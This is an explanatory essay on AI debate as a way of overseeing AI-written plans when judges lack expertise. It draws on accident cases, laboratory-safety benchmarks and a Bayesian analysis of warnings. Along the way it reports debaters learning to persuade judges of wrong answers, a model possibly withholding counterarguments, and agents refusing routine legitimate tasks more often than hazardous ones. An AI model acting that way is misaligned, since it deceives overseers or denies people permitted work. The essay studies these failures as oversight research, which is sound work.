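# When judges lack the expertise to recognize a dangerous step in a plan

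## Debate over a long plan and what the judge must contribute

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems take opposing sides on a question, such as whether a proposed plan is safe to carry out, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and decides which is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems, and other researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, code and general science. Technical plans are particularly difficult because a debater may point to the step that would cause harm and the judge may still see nothing wrong with it.

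### The game and its purpose

In the original version of debate, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because the game is zero-sum, each debater has reason only to raise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could be told to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing".

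In a debate over a long plan, one debater defends the plan and the other attacks it. The judge need not read the whole plan, because the debaters can reveal the parts they dispute. Irving and colleagues had in mind answers as long as a hundred-page report, and they hoped that one debater could warn the judge of a harmful answer without the judge seeing most of it.

The verdicts serve as a training signal. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a single model to act as both a generator that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that attacks the solution. A weaker model, which they left unchanged, judged each exchange by voting eight times. If the generator won a share *r* of the votes, its reward was *r* and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. In the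 runs without a critic, the generator soon learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong solutions. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic took part.

Debate is meant for tasks that people cannot judge directly. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognize a good performance of others that they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip, an example from Irving and colleagues. But some outputs contain flaws too subtle or too deeply buried for a person to notice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a whole research project in quantitative social science, which even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. A second AI system could point out flaws, but its objections may also be flawed, and so may the replies. Debate continues the exchange until it reaches a claim small enough for the judge to check.

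Counting prime numbers shows how far this narrowing can go. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are below one million, and the judge has no time to count. The debater must split the total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half, the opponent chooses again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime and knows who lied. In complexity theory, a judge restricted to polynomial time (computation that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) can use debate to settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks answers directly can settle only problems in the class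 NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies them. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and concede that it treats the judge as limited but never mistaken.

With real judges, debate depends on the central claim of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They called this an empirical matter and had little evidence for it at the time. In their one formal experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, an image classifier that could not otherwise see the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Tests with people came later, and the overall record is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found gains for human judges on unfamiliar scientific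 topics but none in most settings with weaker AI judges. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list reliable human input among the assumptions their argument needs, and do not think anyone can yet make a strong version of that argument.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system or human expert argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. They meant this setup to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model can earn approval by sounding right. Consultancy is also how most people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly compares it to one person deciding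 whether to accept one model's answer. For example, a person might ask an AI system for a laboratory procedure and then ask the same system whether the procedure is safe.

### The passport and the capped bottle

The best-known illustration of debate is about choosing where to go on holiday. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a public summary of the proposal, one debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which seems to rule out Bali, but the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither debater expects to change the judge's mind by saying more.

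The judge in this story contributes the background knowledge needed to make sense of the facts each debater supplies. The judge already knows what a passport is for and why a late one ruins a trip abroad. The judge may never have heard of the expedited service, but once a debater mentions it, the judge can see why it matters and quickly compare two weeks with the departure date. If the claim about two weeks were false, the other debater could say so and the judge could look it up.

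Suppose a laboratory plan has two hundred steps, and in step 140 a technician pours a leftover mixture into a bottle, caps it and leaves it overnight. If the mixture slowly gives off gas, pressure will build until the bottle bursts. The attacking debater highlights this step without comment. The defending debater replies, correctly, that laboratories keep liquids in capped bottles every day. There is no mention of gas in the step, so the judge has no reason to think of it.

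No fixed policy towards highlighted steps lets the judge tell dangerous plans from safe ones, because a bare highlight looks the same whether the hazard is real or invented. If the judge rejects every plan that contains a highlighted step, a dishonest debater can block any plan by highlighting a harmless line. If the judge ignores highlights, the honest debater's warning is useless.

### Why more of the plan does not help

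A judge can have an information gap or an expertise gap. A judge with an information gap, like the traveller who has not heard of expedited passports, has not seen a fact or text that the debaters have seen, but would understand it if they showed it. A judge with an expertise gap, like the one looking at step 140, can see the relevant text but does not know enough to tell what it implies.

Information gaps are much easier to create in an experiment than expertise gaps, and much of the early evidence comes from them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that its test with handwritten digits used a judge that lacked knowledge in place of one that lacked capabilities. Michael and colleagues hid a science-fiction story of about 27,700 characters from the judge and let the debaters quote up to about 1.8% of it in each round. They call the result an "expertise gap", but it is an information gap, because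 by their own account it would disappear if the debaters could continue until they had revealed the entire story. Every test reader with the story and unlimited time had answered the questions they used correctly.

The laboratory judge can read all two hundred steps, with the list of ingredients, and still not know that two of the ingredients react. The plan doesn't state the chemistry it relies on, so reading more pages only adds lines that look as ordinary as step 140. A judge with a few months to spare could close the expertise gap by studying a textbook, but a debate allows only minutes and a few hundred words. The small part of the textbook that bears on this step would help, if it were put in terms the judge can follow.

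*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares the two situations, using AI models as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone, but not better than giving the judge the article. When the debaters and the judge saw the same material and differed only in skill, debate brought a small advantage or none. These results fit the distinction well, although a weak AI model is an imperfect stand-in for an intelligent person who doesn't know chemistry. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) treats a judge's lack of knowledge as a limit separate from bias and limited thinking power. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions involve more fields than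 any one person has mastered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that judges and future systems will also differ in reasoning ability and persuasiveness.

Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge does not know what most of the words mean. Irving and colleagues propose that the debaters keep arguing until the dispute shrinks to a single inference whose form the judge can check. Suppose both debaters accept that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has met none of these terms can still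 see that the object must be unique. They expected this solution to leave readers uneasy.

This should worry someone reviewing laboratory plans even more. The proof dispute ends in a purely logical step that a layperson can check by its form, but the dispute over the bottle ends in the factual premise that this mixture gives off gas, and the judge can't tell from the form of the argument whether that is true.

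### The five links of a successful warning

For a warning to prevent harm, the debater must know the hazard, point to the step and give a reason. The judge must then be able to test that reason and must base the verdict on the result. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time when the earlier ones held, all five would hold only about 59% of the time.

The first requirement is that a debater knows about the hazard, because nothing later in the process can make up for missing knowledge. The two debaters are often copies of one model, so if the attacker doesn't know about a hazard, the defender probably doesn't either, and the plan passes without an objection. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, saw a version of this in code and logic puzzles where the judge could see everything. Debate beat consultancy in three of their five pairings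 of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had nothing to add. They acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample.

A debater that knows of a hazard can still fail to point to it. In the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran, 46% of the judges' mistakes involved an honest debater who had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that a model in training might avoid good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. An attacker can also mark too many steps, perhaps thirty, so that the judge cannot tell which one matters. The rule in the Lemma 23.8 example guards against this by making the attacker name the *first* mistake, which commits it to one place so that it cannot switch to another when the objection fails.

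The judge needs a debater's reason for highlighting a step in order to examine it, but the format of a debate may leave little room for that reason. When Kenton and colleagues trained their mathematics critic without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance, but it also stopped the critic from making finer points that might have helped the judge, a drawback the researchers acknowledge. In some fields a debater may have to withhold the reason altogether, since explaining how a step causes harm can show a reader how to cause it.

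A judge's lack of expertise weakens debate when the judge has to test the debaters' claims. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes it a condition of any useful experiment that the judge can check some facts, and gives the example of a coin flip that only the debaters have seen. They can argue about it for ever and the judge will learn nothing. "The mixture gives off gas" is just as untestable until the debater connects it to something the judge can look up or already knows. Judges who cannot test a claim may stop trying. In the two pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that the AI judges checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Even a competent judge has nothing definite to test in an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can locate.

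The judge can still reach the wrong verdict after a sound test. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which a layperson sided with the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. Judges can also go wrong by deciding too early. In a third of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can also mislead the judge with true evidence through the way they frame it.

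In training, a wrong verdict lets one bad plan through and also affects how debaters argue later. Debaters are rewarded according to the verdict, so one that gives a true warning and loses receives the same penalty as one that lies and loses. If judges regularly fail to recognise a certain kind of hazard, debaters will learn to stop mentioning it.

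## Why a dangerous step can look harmless, and how often it is missed

A step in a plan can be dangerous for reasons its wording does not show. It may interact with another step, as with the capped bottle in step 140, where the mixture and the cap would each be harmless without the other. A quantity in the step, such as a temperature or a waiting time, may cross a threshold. A safeguard may be missing, or the system may be in an unusual state when someone carries the step out. The step's real purpose may also differ from its description.

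Accident investigations are a good record of how dangerous steps looked beforehand, because investigators reconstruct what staff did and work out which question would have stopped them. In the four accidents described here, people who worked in the field had approved the step, and a judge with no training would have been even less likely to object.

### The 175th batch

T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive called MCMT in a reactor that held about 2,450 gallons. Operators heated the ingredients until they reacted, then ran cooling water to control the temperature. A non-expert would see nothing odd in this, since cooks do much the same when they turn down the heat under a pan.

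On 19 December 2007 the operators reported a cooling problem, and at 1:33 p.m. the reactor burst and its contents exploded. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) later tested the recipe. According to its announcement, reprinted by TheBigRedGuide, the recipe produced two heat-releasing reactions. One was the reaction T2 wanted. The other released still more heat, but it began only if the batch became hotter than usual, so it never started while the cooling worked.

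A chemical engineer would have asked what happens if the cooling stops, and whether anything else in the reactor starts to react as the temperature rises. A single fault was enough to stop the cooling. CSB suggests a blocked water pipe or a failed valve, and ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023), a consultancy's summary of the case, attributes the failure to a design without redundancy. The official report, CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), lists recognizing reactive hazards first among its key issues.

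The explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people. *T2 Laboratories, Reactive Hazard Recognition*, by Hall, Nikityn and colleagues, reports that 28 of the injured were members of the public in neighbouring businesses and that debris landed up to a mile away. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Explosion at T2 Laboratories* puts the force at the equivalent of 1,400 pounds of TNT.

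This was the company's 175th batch. Had a debater warned about the cooling, the defender could have answered truthfully that T2 had made the additive 174 times without an explosion, and many judges would have found that convincing. But that record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if each batch had a 1.7% chance of exploding, a company would get through 174 of them about one time in twenty. CSB also found that earlier production had included a number of near-misses and that T2 still had not recognised the underlying hazard. A debater who knew about the near-misses could have used the company's record against the defender.

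### A sterility check with a clean result

In June 2014, a scientist working under high containment at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes anthrax (*CDC Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax*, 2014). The purpose was to test whether mass spectrometry, which identifies substances by the mass of their molecules, could detect anthrax faster than conventional methods. The samples were going to laboratories with lower containment, so the bacteria had to be dead before they left.

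According to CDC, staff treated the samples with chemicals for 10 minutes and spread a portion on plates of growth medium to see whether anything was still alive. After 24 hours nothing had grown. They then moved the remaining samples, which had by then spent 24 hours in the chemicals, to the other laboratories.

To a non-expert, this step looks more careful than most in a laboratory plan. The staff kill the bacteria, test whether they are dead and move them only after a clean result. A microbiologist would ask whether the samples contained spores, a dormant form of the bacterium that is much harder to kill, and whether one day was long enough for a few survivors to become visible. The plan gives both times, but a judge who does not know the thresholds cannot tell that 10 minutes and 24 hours might be too short.

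Eight days after the work began, a scientist noticed growth on the anthrax plate. CDC explained in testimony that the material on the plate had received only the 10-minute treatment, so the growth did not prove that the samples in the other laboratories were alive. But in later experiments, a very small number of spores survived even 24 hours in the chemicals. In a statement reproduced in DoveMed's *CDC Director Releases After Action Report*, CDC called this "not unexpected", since spores usually resist chemicals much better than growing cells.

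About 75 staff members were under observation or taking antibiotics by 19 June, according to Infection Control Today's *CDC Lab Determines Possible Staff Exposure to Anthrax* (2014). None of them fell ill. MLO's *CDC releases report on anthrax incident* (2014) reports the CDC's conclusion that exposure to live anthrax was extremely unlikely, though not impossible. A debater who objected to the step would therefore have been right about the flaw but could easily have exaggerated the harm. The CDC's review also criticised staff for knowing too little of the published research and for using a dangerous strain where a harmless one would have done, so some of the specialists lacked relevant expertise too.

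### A missing treatment and a reused flag

On 25 April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began treating Flint River water at its own plant. Officials presented this as a temporary change until a new pipeline was ready. A layperson would probably have asked whether the river was clean, but a water engineer would have asked what the new water would do to the pipes. Detroit had added orthophosphate, which forms a protective layer inside lead pipes, while Flint added no corrosion control.

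The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, which Michigan's governor appointed, reported in March 2016 that state regulators had misread the federal rule on lead. The regulators had told the city of nearly 100,000 people that it could monitor its water for a year before deciding whether it needed corrosion control. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and her colleagues found that the share of children under five with elevated lead in their blood rose from 2.4% to 4.9% after the city switched its water source. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the surrounding county killed at least 12 people over the same period, although researchers have disputed how much of it the water caused.

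A missing safeguard is especially hard for a debater to point out because there is no line in the plan to quote. The debater attacking the plan has to persuade the judge that something should be there. In Flint, a judge could have understood one piece of evidence without knowing any chemistry. In October 2014, General Motors stopped using the city's water at its engine plant because the water was corroding the parts.

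The accident at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, happened on 1 August 2012, the day it began using new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme. Its engineers had reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on a trading function the firm stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The planned step was to install the new code on eight servers and set the flag to "yes" for the relevant orders. A technician copied the code to only seven of them. On the eighth server, the flag started the old function, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled them.

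A software engineer would have asked whether anything else still responded to the flag, and whether someone had checked that all eight servers were running the same version. The instruction itself was fine, but the state of one machine made it dangerous, and no reader of the plan could see that. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

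The firm's system had sent staff 97 emails before the market opened that morning, with an error message that named the old function. The emails flagged the function without explaining why it was dangerous, and nobody acted on them.

### Steps whose purpose differs from their description

None of the four accidents involved deception, but some plans are deliberately worded to look harmless. For example, the budget for a construction project might include a consultancy fee for a local firm. Such fees are common, but an auditor would ask who owns the firm, and might learn that it belongs to the official who grants the building permit.

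Deception reduces what a judge can learn from the text. The production records at T2 and the water plan in Flint were honest, so an expert who read them carefully had a fair chance of noticing the problem. Someone who disguises a dangerous step deliberately removes the clues from the description. The judge then has to find the evidence elsewhere, in the register of company owners or, for a scientific plan, in what the materials actually are.

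### How often people and models recognise a hazard

Accidents show that people miss hazards but not how often, because nobody investigates the plans that a reviewer stopped in time. The obvious experiment is to give the same plans to laypeople and trained staff and count the hazards each group finds. The main benchmarks for laboratory safety don't include this comparison, although two include some human results.

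*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 people, mostly graduate students, 25 multiple-choice questions each on laboratory safety. They averaged 65.52% and the best scored 83%, while guessing would give 25%. They had to answer from memory, usually within 15 minutes. The researchers believe that experts with access to reference works could come close to a perfect score. The result gives some indication of what laboratory workers remember, but it doesn't show how much better they do than untrained people. It also suggests that a judge should be able to look things up.

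Zhou and colleagues wrote 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, mainly to test AI models. They had specialists check the material and ran 19 models that were current in late 2024. GPT-4o did best on the text-only questions, getting 86.55% right. The scenarios were harder. When models had to list the hazards in a scene, the best, GPT-4o-mini, covered 67.85% of those on the experts' list. Models averaged 70.31% on common hazards but only 52.91% on problems caused by operating equipment wrongly.

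Models did much better when given a specific unsafe action and asked what it would lead to, with a best score of 85.85%. The two tasks are not strictly comparable, since the other requires a complete list rather than a single consequence. Still, the result is encouraging for debate, where one side's job is to tell the judge which step to think about.

GPT-4o-mini led in listing hazards partly because it wrote more. Once the researchers limited every model to the same number of hazards, GPT-4o overtook it. The longer lists were also uneven. In one scenario, students heated flammable solvents in open containers, and GPT-4o repeatedly listed the risk of fire but left out burns from the hot containers and illness from breathing the vapour. A debater that did this could raise three versions of one objection and leave out the hazard that matters.

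Another of their experiments tested whether a little background knowledge would help. GPT-4o wrote a hint of about 140 tokens (roughly 100 words) with general precautions for the topic of each question, without seeing the question itself. The hints raised the accuracy of a weak model, Vicuna-13B, by 22.78%. Stronger models gained little, and some got worse, probably because they already knew what the hints contained. Retrieving longer passages from safety documents lowered most models' scores, even though the passages were accurate. The researchers suspect that the extra text distracted the models from the details of the question. Giving a judge everything on a topic may therefore lead to worse judgments.

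These models are now well out of date, so their scores don't show the limits of today's AI. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, though stronger ones have appeared since. The benchmark has 164 tasks for a laboratory robot, with pictures from the robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. In one test, a model answers multiple-choice questions about the tasks. In a second, "semi-open" test, it has to name what is unsafe, describe the hazard and write a safe plan.

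The models scored an average of 32.0 percentage points lower on the semi-open test than on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2, which had the best semi-open result, fell from 76.4 to 53.7. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because matching an expert's list of hazards is harder than choosing one of several answers. But people with training in the field fell only from 92.0 to 87.3 on the same two tests, so most of the models' drop seems to reflect a real weakness.

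Multiple-choice results were also a poor predictor of which model would be safer. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2, but in the semi-open test Claude scored 51.2 and GPT-4o scored 41.7. This matters when choosing a model as debater or judge, because a judge reading a plan isn't shown the right answer among a set of options, as in a multiple-choice question.

The most worrying result concerns serious hazards, for which the correct response was to stop and call for help or to refuse the task. The trained people rated the danger too low in 5.5% of these cases, compared with 32.9% for GPT-5.2 and 22.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest rate of the models in the main comparison.

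### AI judges compared with experts

A judge also has to decide how bad a hazard is, and AI models differ from experts on this in ways that a simple accuracy score would not show. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to rate how 12 commercial models responded to chemistry and biology requests that could lead to harm. Three specialists rated a sample of the same material. Their agreement with each other was 0.91 on how well a model resisted misuse and 0.85 on how harmful its answers were, where 1 is perfect agreement.

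The AI judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the specialists did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Rank correlation is a different statistic, so these numbers should not be compared too closely with other figures. However, the judge scored the answers 23.8 and 18.4 points higher than the specialists did on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models and not to measure how dangerous each one is.

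They were rating AI answers, not steps in a plan, so the exact figures may not carry over to debate. The pattern would matter if it did. A judge who ranks risks well but consistently rates them too high or too low can tell which of two plans is riskier. The same judge is much less reliable at deciding whether a single plan's risk is acceptable, which is the usual question in a debate over safety.

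Experts do not always agree with each other either. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral candidates with relevant training rate answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions, which took almost an hour and a half per answer. When the raters gave one overall score for harm, their agreement was only 0.568, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much higher when they rated separately whether someone could carry out what the answer described (0.811) and whether it added to what was already public (0.768). Li and colleagues think the overall score left each rater to decide how to weigh these two things, and that each did so differently.

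AI judges did poorly when Li and colleagues simply asked them for a rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, had an agreement score of 0.548 with the experts on whether an answer could be carried out. The score rose to 0.764 when the model worked through a checklist. Part of what looks like missing expertise may therefore come from a vague question, and "Is this step dangerous?" is probably a bad question for any judge, human or AI.

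### Refusals that follow the wording

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents decline hazardous biological work. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, often containing alarming words such as "pathogen". The other 46 are fictional requests that resemble ordinary research but involve a hazard that the text does not reveal. The researchers published only two examples and restrict access to the full set, which is accepted practice in biosecurity research.

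Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine, legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the legitimate tasks more often. They conclude that refusals depend on the surface wording of a request rather than the underlying biology.

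Their stronger evidence for this is the higher refusal rate on routine tasks, because a system that understood the biology should have refused hazardous tasks more often. They also take the correlation of 0.91 between routine and hazardous refusals across combinations as a sign of a single trigger, but a cautious system would refuse more of everything whatever its trigger was.

The refusals also came mostly from filters, which AI companies use to screen requests before the model can reason about them. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only 4%. Because these filters react to words, their refusals are weak evidence of what the model would have noticed.

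One version of the test was closer to a debate judge's work. The researchers asked the models to decide whether a task should go ahead and to name the kind of risk, and counted a refusal as correct only if the risk matched one that a human reviewer had chosen. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were simply asked to do the work. The researchers call this small gain preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests that few decisions remained to study. Even at 19.6%, the models missed the hazard or never got to consider it in about four out of five tasks.

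Models look better on other tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses matched prompts that differ only in the biological target and its level of risk. On its public leaderboard, nine models refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless prompts they refuse ranges from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. At least one model can therefore separate the two kinds very well when the target's name reveals the danger. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic also recognised and refused a task whose purpose had been deliberately hidden. Results are also changing quickly. LatchBio, which helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, reports in *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* that an updated Grok 4.6 did better on that benchmark than any model the company had tested before.

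### Blind spots that debaters and judges share

A debater cannot explain a hazard it does not recognise, which leaves the judge as the only check. If the judge is an AI, the outcome depends heavily on whether it misses the same hazards as the attacker. GPT-5.2 missed 33% of serious hazards in LABSHIELD. If attacker and judge each had that miss rate and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same hazard about 11% of the time. If they were copies of one model with identical blind spots, the judge would catch nothing the attacker missed, and the figure would stay at 33%.

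In LABSHIELD, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o score plans from AI models, including its own, and from trained people. They also compared each plan with one from human experts. GPT-4o gave its own plans 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. It gave the trained people's plans 88.4, and 85.4% of those matched. A plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, but the researchers conclude that GPT-4o scored plans too high and overlooked subtle safety violations. It also gave high scores to other models' plans, such as 86.6 for GPT-5.2, whose plans matched the experts' half the time.

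These benchmarks may underestimate what a debater could do. The models answered once, with no opponent and no reward for finding a fault. A model trained as an attacker over thousands of rounds might search a plan more thoroughly. Zhou and colleagues found that most models covered more hazards when they had to list five instead of three, although going from five to ten helped less. Training can help a model find what it has already partly learned, but winning debates seems less likely to teach it chemistry that neither it nor the judge has learned.

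Using models from different companies as attacker and judge is an easy precaution, since each would cover some of the other's gaps. In LABSHIELD, GPT-4o was poor at recognising symbols, scoring 57.1%, which could make it misread a warning label. Claude 4 Sonnet was weaker at working out what would happen if conditions changed, scoring 72.2% against GPT-4o's 94.4%. However, all models may share some gaps. Sun and colleagues report that models tend to concentrate on opaque, high-contrast objects and overlook transparent glassware. If both debaters and the judge overlook the same flask, none of them will mention it.

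## From a highlighted step to an explanation the judge can check

An attacker that recognises a hazard can start by highlighting the step. The more often the attacker also highlights steps in safe plans, the less the judge should conclude from this. The judge can calculate how likely the plan is to be dangerous, given the highlight, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence.

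### What a highlight is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of plans hide a serious hazard, and that the attacker, which may stay silent if it finds nothing wrong, highlights a step in 90% of dangerous plans and 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 plans, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are safe, so the attacker makes 180 correct highlights and 490 mistaken ones. A plan with a highlight therefore has a 180 in 670 chance of being dangerous, or about 27%. Most highlights are false alarms because there are so many more safe plans than dangerous ones.

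If the attacker has to object to every plan, all 10,000 get a highlight, so the judge learns nothing from it and the probability stays at 2%. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the debaters choose what to argue for and may both give the same answer, so an attacker could agree that a plan is safe. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, and rewards can have the same effect. The mathematics critic that Kenton and colleagues trained gained nothing by approving a correct solution. An attacker trained this way would probably learn to object to everything.

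An explanation gives the judge something to test. Suppose it passes the judge's checks in 80% of the cases where the hazard is real and 10% of the cases where it isn't. If the attacker may stay silent, 144 of the 180 correct warnings and 49 of the 490 false ones pass, so a plan whose warning passes has a 144 in 193 chance of being dangerous, or about 75%. If the attacker must always object, 160 correct warnings and 980 false ones pass, and the chance is about 14%.

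Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds:

odds after the check = odds before the check × (chance of passing if the hazard is real ÷ chance of passing if it is not)

The factor in brackets is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so a passed check multiplies the odds by eight whatever they were before. A judge would improve more by passing fewer false warnings than by passing more real ones. Raising the pass rate for real warnings from 80% to 95% would lift the 75% only to 78%, while cutting the pass rate for false warnings from 10% to 5% would lift it to 85%.

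Even a 14% chance of danger may be enough to stop a plan when the possible harm is a death and the delay is an afternoon. But a judge who follows that policy with the attacker that always objects will stop 1,140 plans to catch 160 dangerous ones. With the attacker that may stay silent, the judge stops 193 plans and catches 144 dangerous ones.

The calculation assumes that the judge knows how common dangerous plans are, and that an attacker forced to object picks the real hazard whenever there is one. It also assumes that whatever led the attacker to highlight a safe step doesn't also mislead the judge. If they share a misconception, false warnings will pass more than 10% of the time. That 10% is the most doubtful number, because training rewards attackers for finding false explanations that pass. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore counts a check as evidence only if there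 is a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever the other side answers. A clarifying question can help the judge choose the next check, but it doesn't count as evidence.

The judge's mistakes also affect training, possibly out of proportion to their number. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the debaters never see the right answers, only the judge's verdicts. In ordinary online learning, a program is shown the right answer after each guess. If a few of the answers it is shown are wrong, it eventually makes about that many extra mistakes. For debate, the paper constructs problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge errs in *k* rounds. These are worst cases designed for a proof, and nobody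 knows how closely real training resembles them.

### The parts of a hazard explanation

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation of an AI system's advice is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice. By this standard, even a true, clear and well-written explanation is useless to a judge who cannot test it. The paper adds that for most tasks, no method of explanation makes verification easy.

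A hazard explanation is easier to test if the attacker divides it into separate claims. It should name the step, the mechanism that leads to harm, the conditions under which this happens, the consequence, the missing safeguard, and an observation that would prove the warning wrong. For the capped bottle in step 140, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Claim about the bottle | How the judge can test it |
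|---|---|---|
| Step | In step 140 a technician caps the leftover mixture and leaves it overnight. | Read the step. |
| Mechanism | Two of the ingredients react slowly and give off gas, which the cap traps. | Look up the pair in a published table of incompatible chemicals. |
| Conditions | The cap is airtight and the mixture stands for several hours. | Read the plan and ask which bottles the laboratory uses. |
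| Consequence | The bottle bursts and throws out glass and liquid. | Rely on common knowledge about sealed containers under pressure. |
| Missing safeguard | The plan doesn't call for a vented cap. | Search the plan. |
| Observation that would prove the warning wrong | A small sample in an open container gives off no gas overnight. | Ask a trained technician to try it. |

The conditions matter because an attacker can state a general truth that doesn't apply to the plan. Two chemicals may react at 60°C but not in a refrigerator. If the plan keeps them refrigerated and the attacker leaves out the temperature, the judge will find the reaction in a reference book and wrongly accept the warning.

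Naming the missing safeguard, a vented cap, gives the defender a specific claim to answer, because the plan either calls for one or doesn't. It also lets the judge see what a correction would cost, which here is the price of a different cap.

The attacker has to say, before anyone checks, what observation would prove its claim wrong. Otherwise, when the sample gives off no gas overnight, the attacker can say that the reaction takes two days, and then that it happens only in larger volumes. If the attacker can't think of such an observation, it probably hasn't made a claim the judge can test.

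### How a non-expert can test each claim

The judge can test some claims against common knowledge, such as the fact that a sealed container bursts if the pressure inside keeps rising. The corroded engine parts in Flint were also evidence that people could understand without expertise. Common knowledge is quick to apply, but it can also mislead the judge, since dangerous steps often look ordinary because they resemble something familiar.

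The judge can use a trusted reference to settle claims about substances, limits, rules or who owns a firm. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the material the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. The judge should therefore open the reference instead of relying on a debater's quotation, and choose it independently if possible.

Arithmetic needs even less trust, because the judge can repeat it. The judge still has to know that the formula and the numbers put into it are correct. Both usually come from a reference or the plan.

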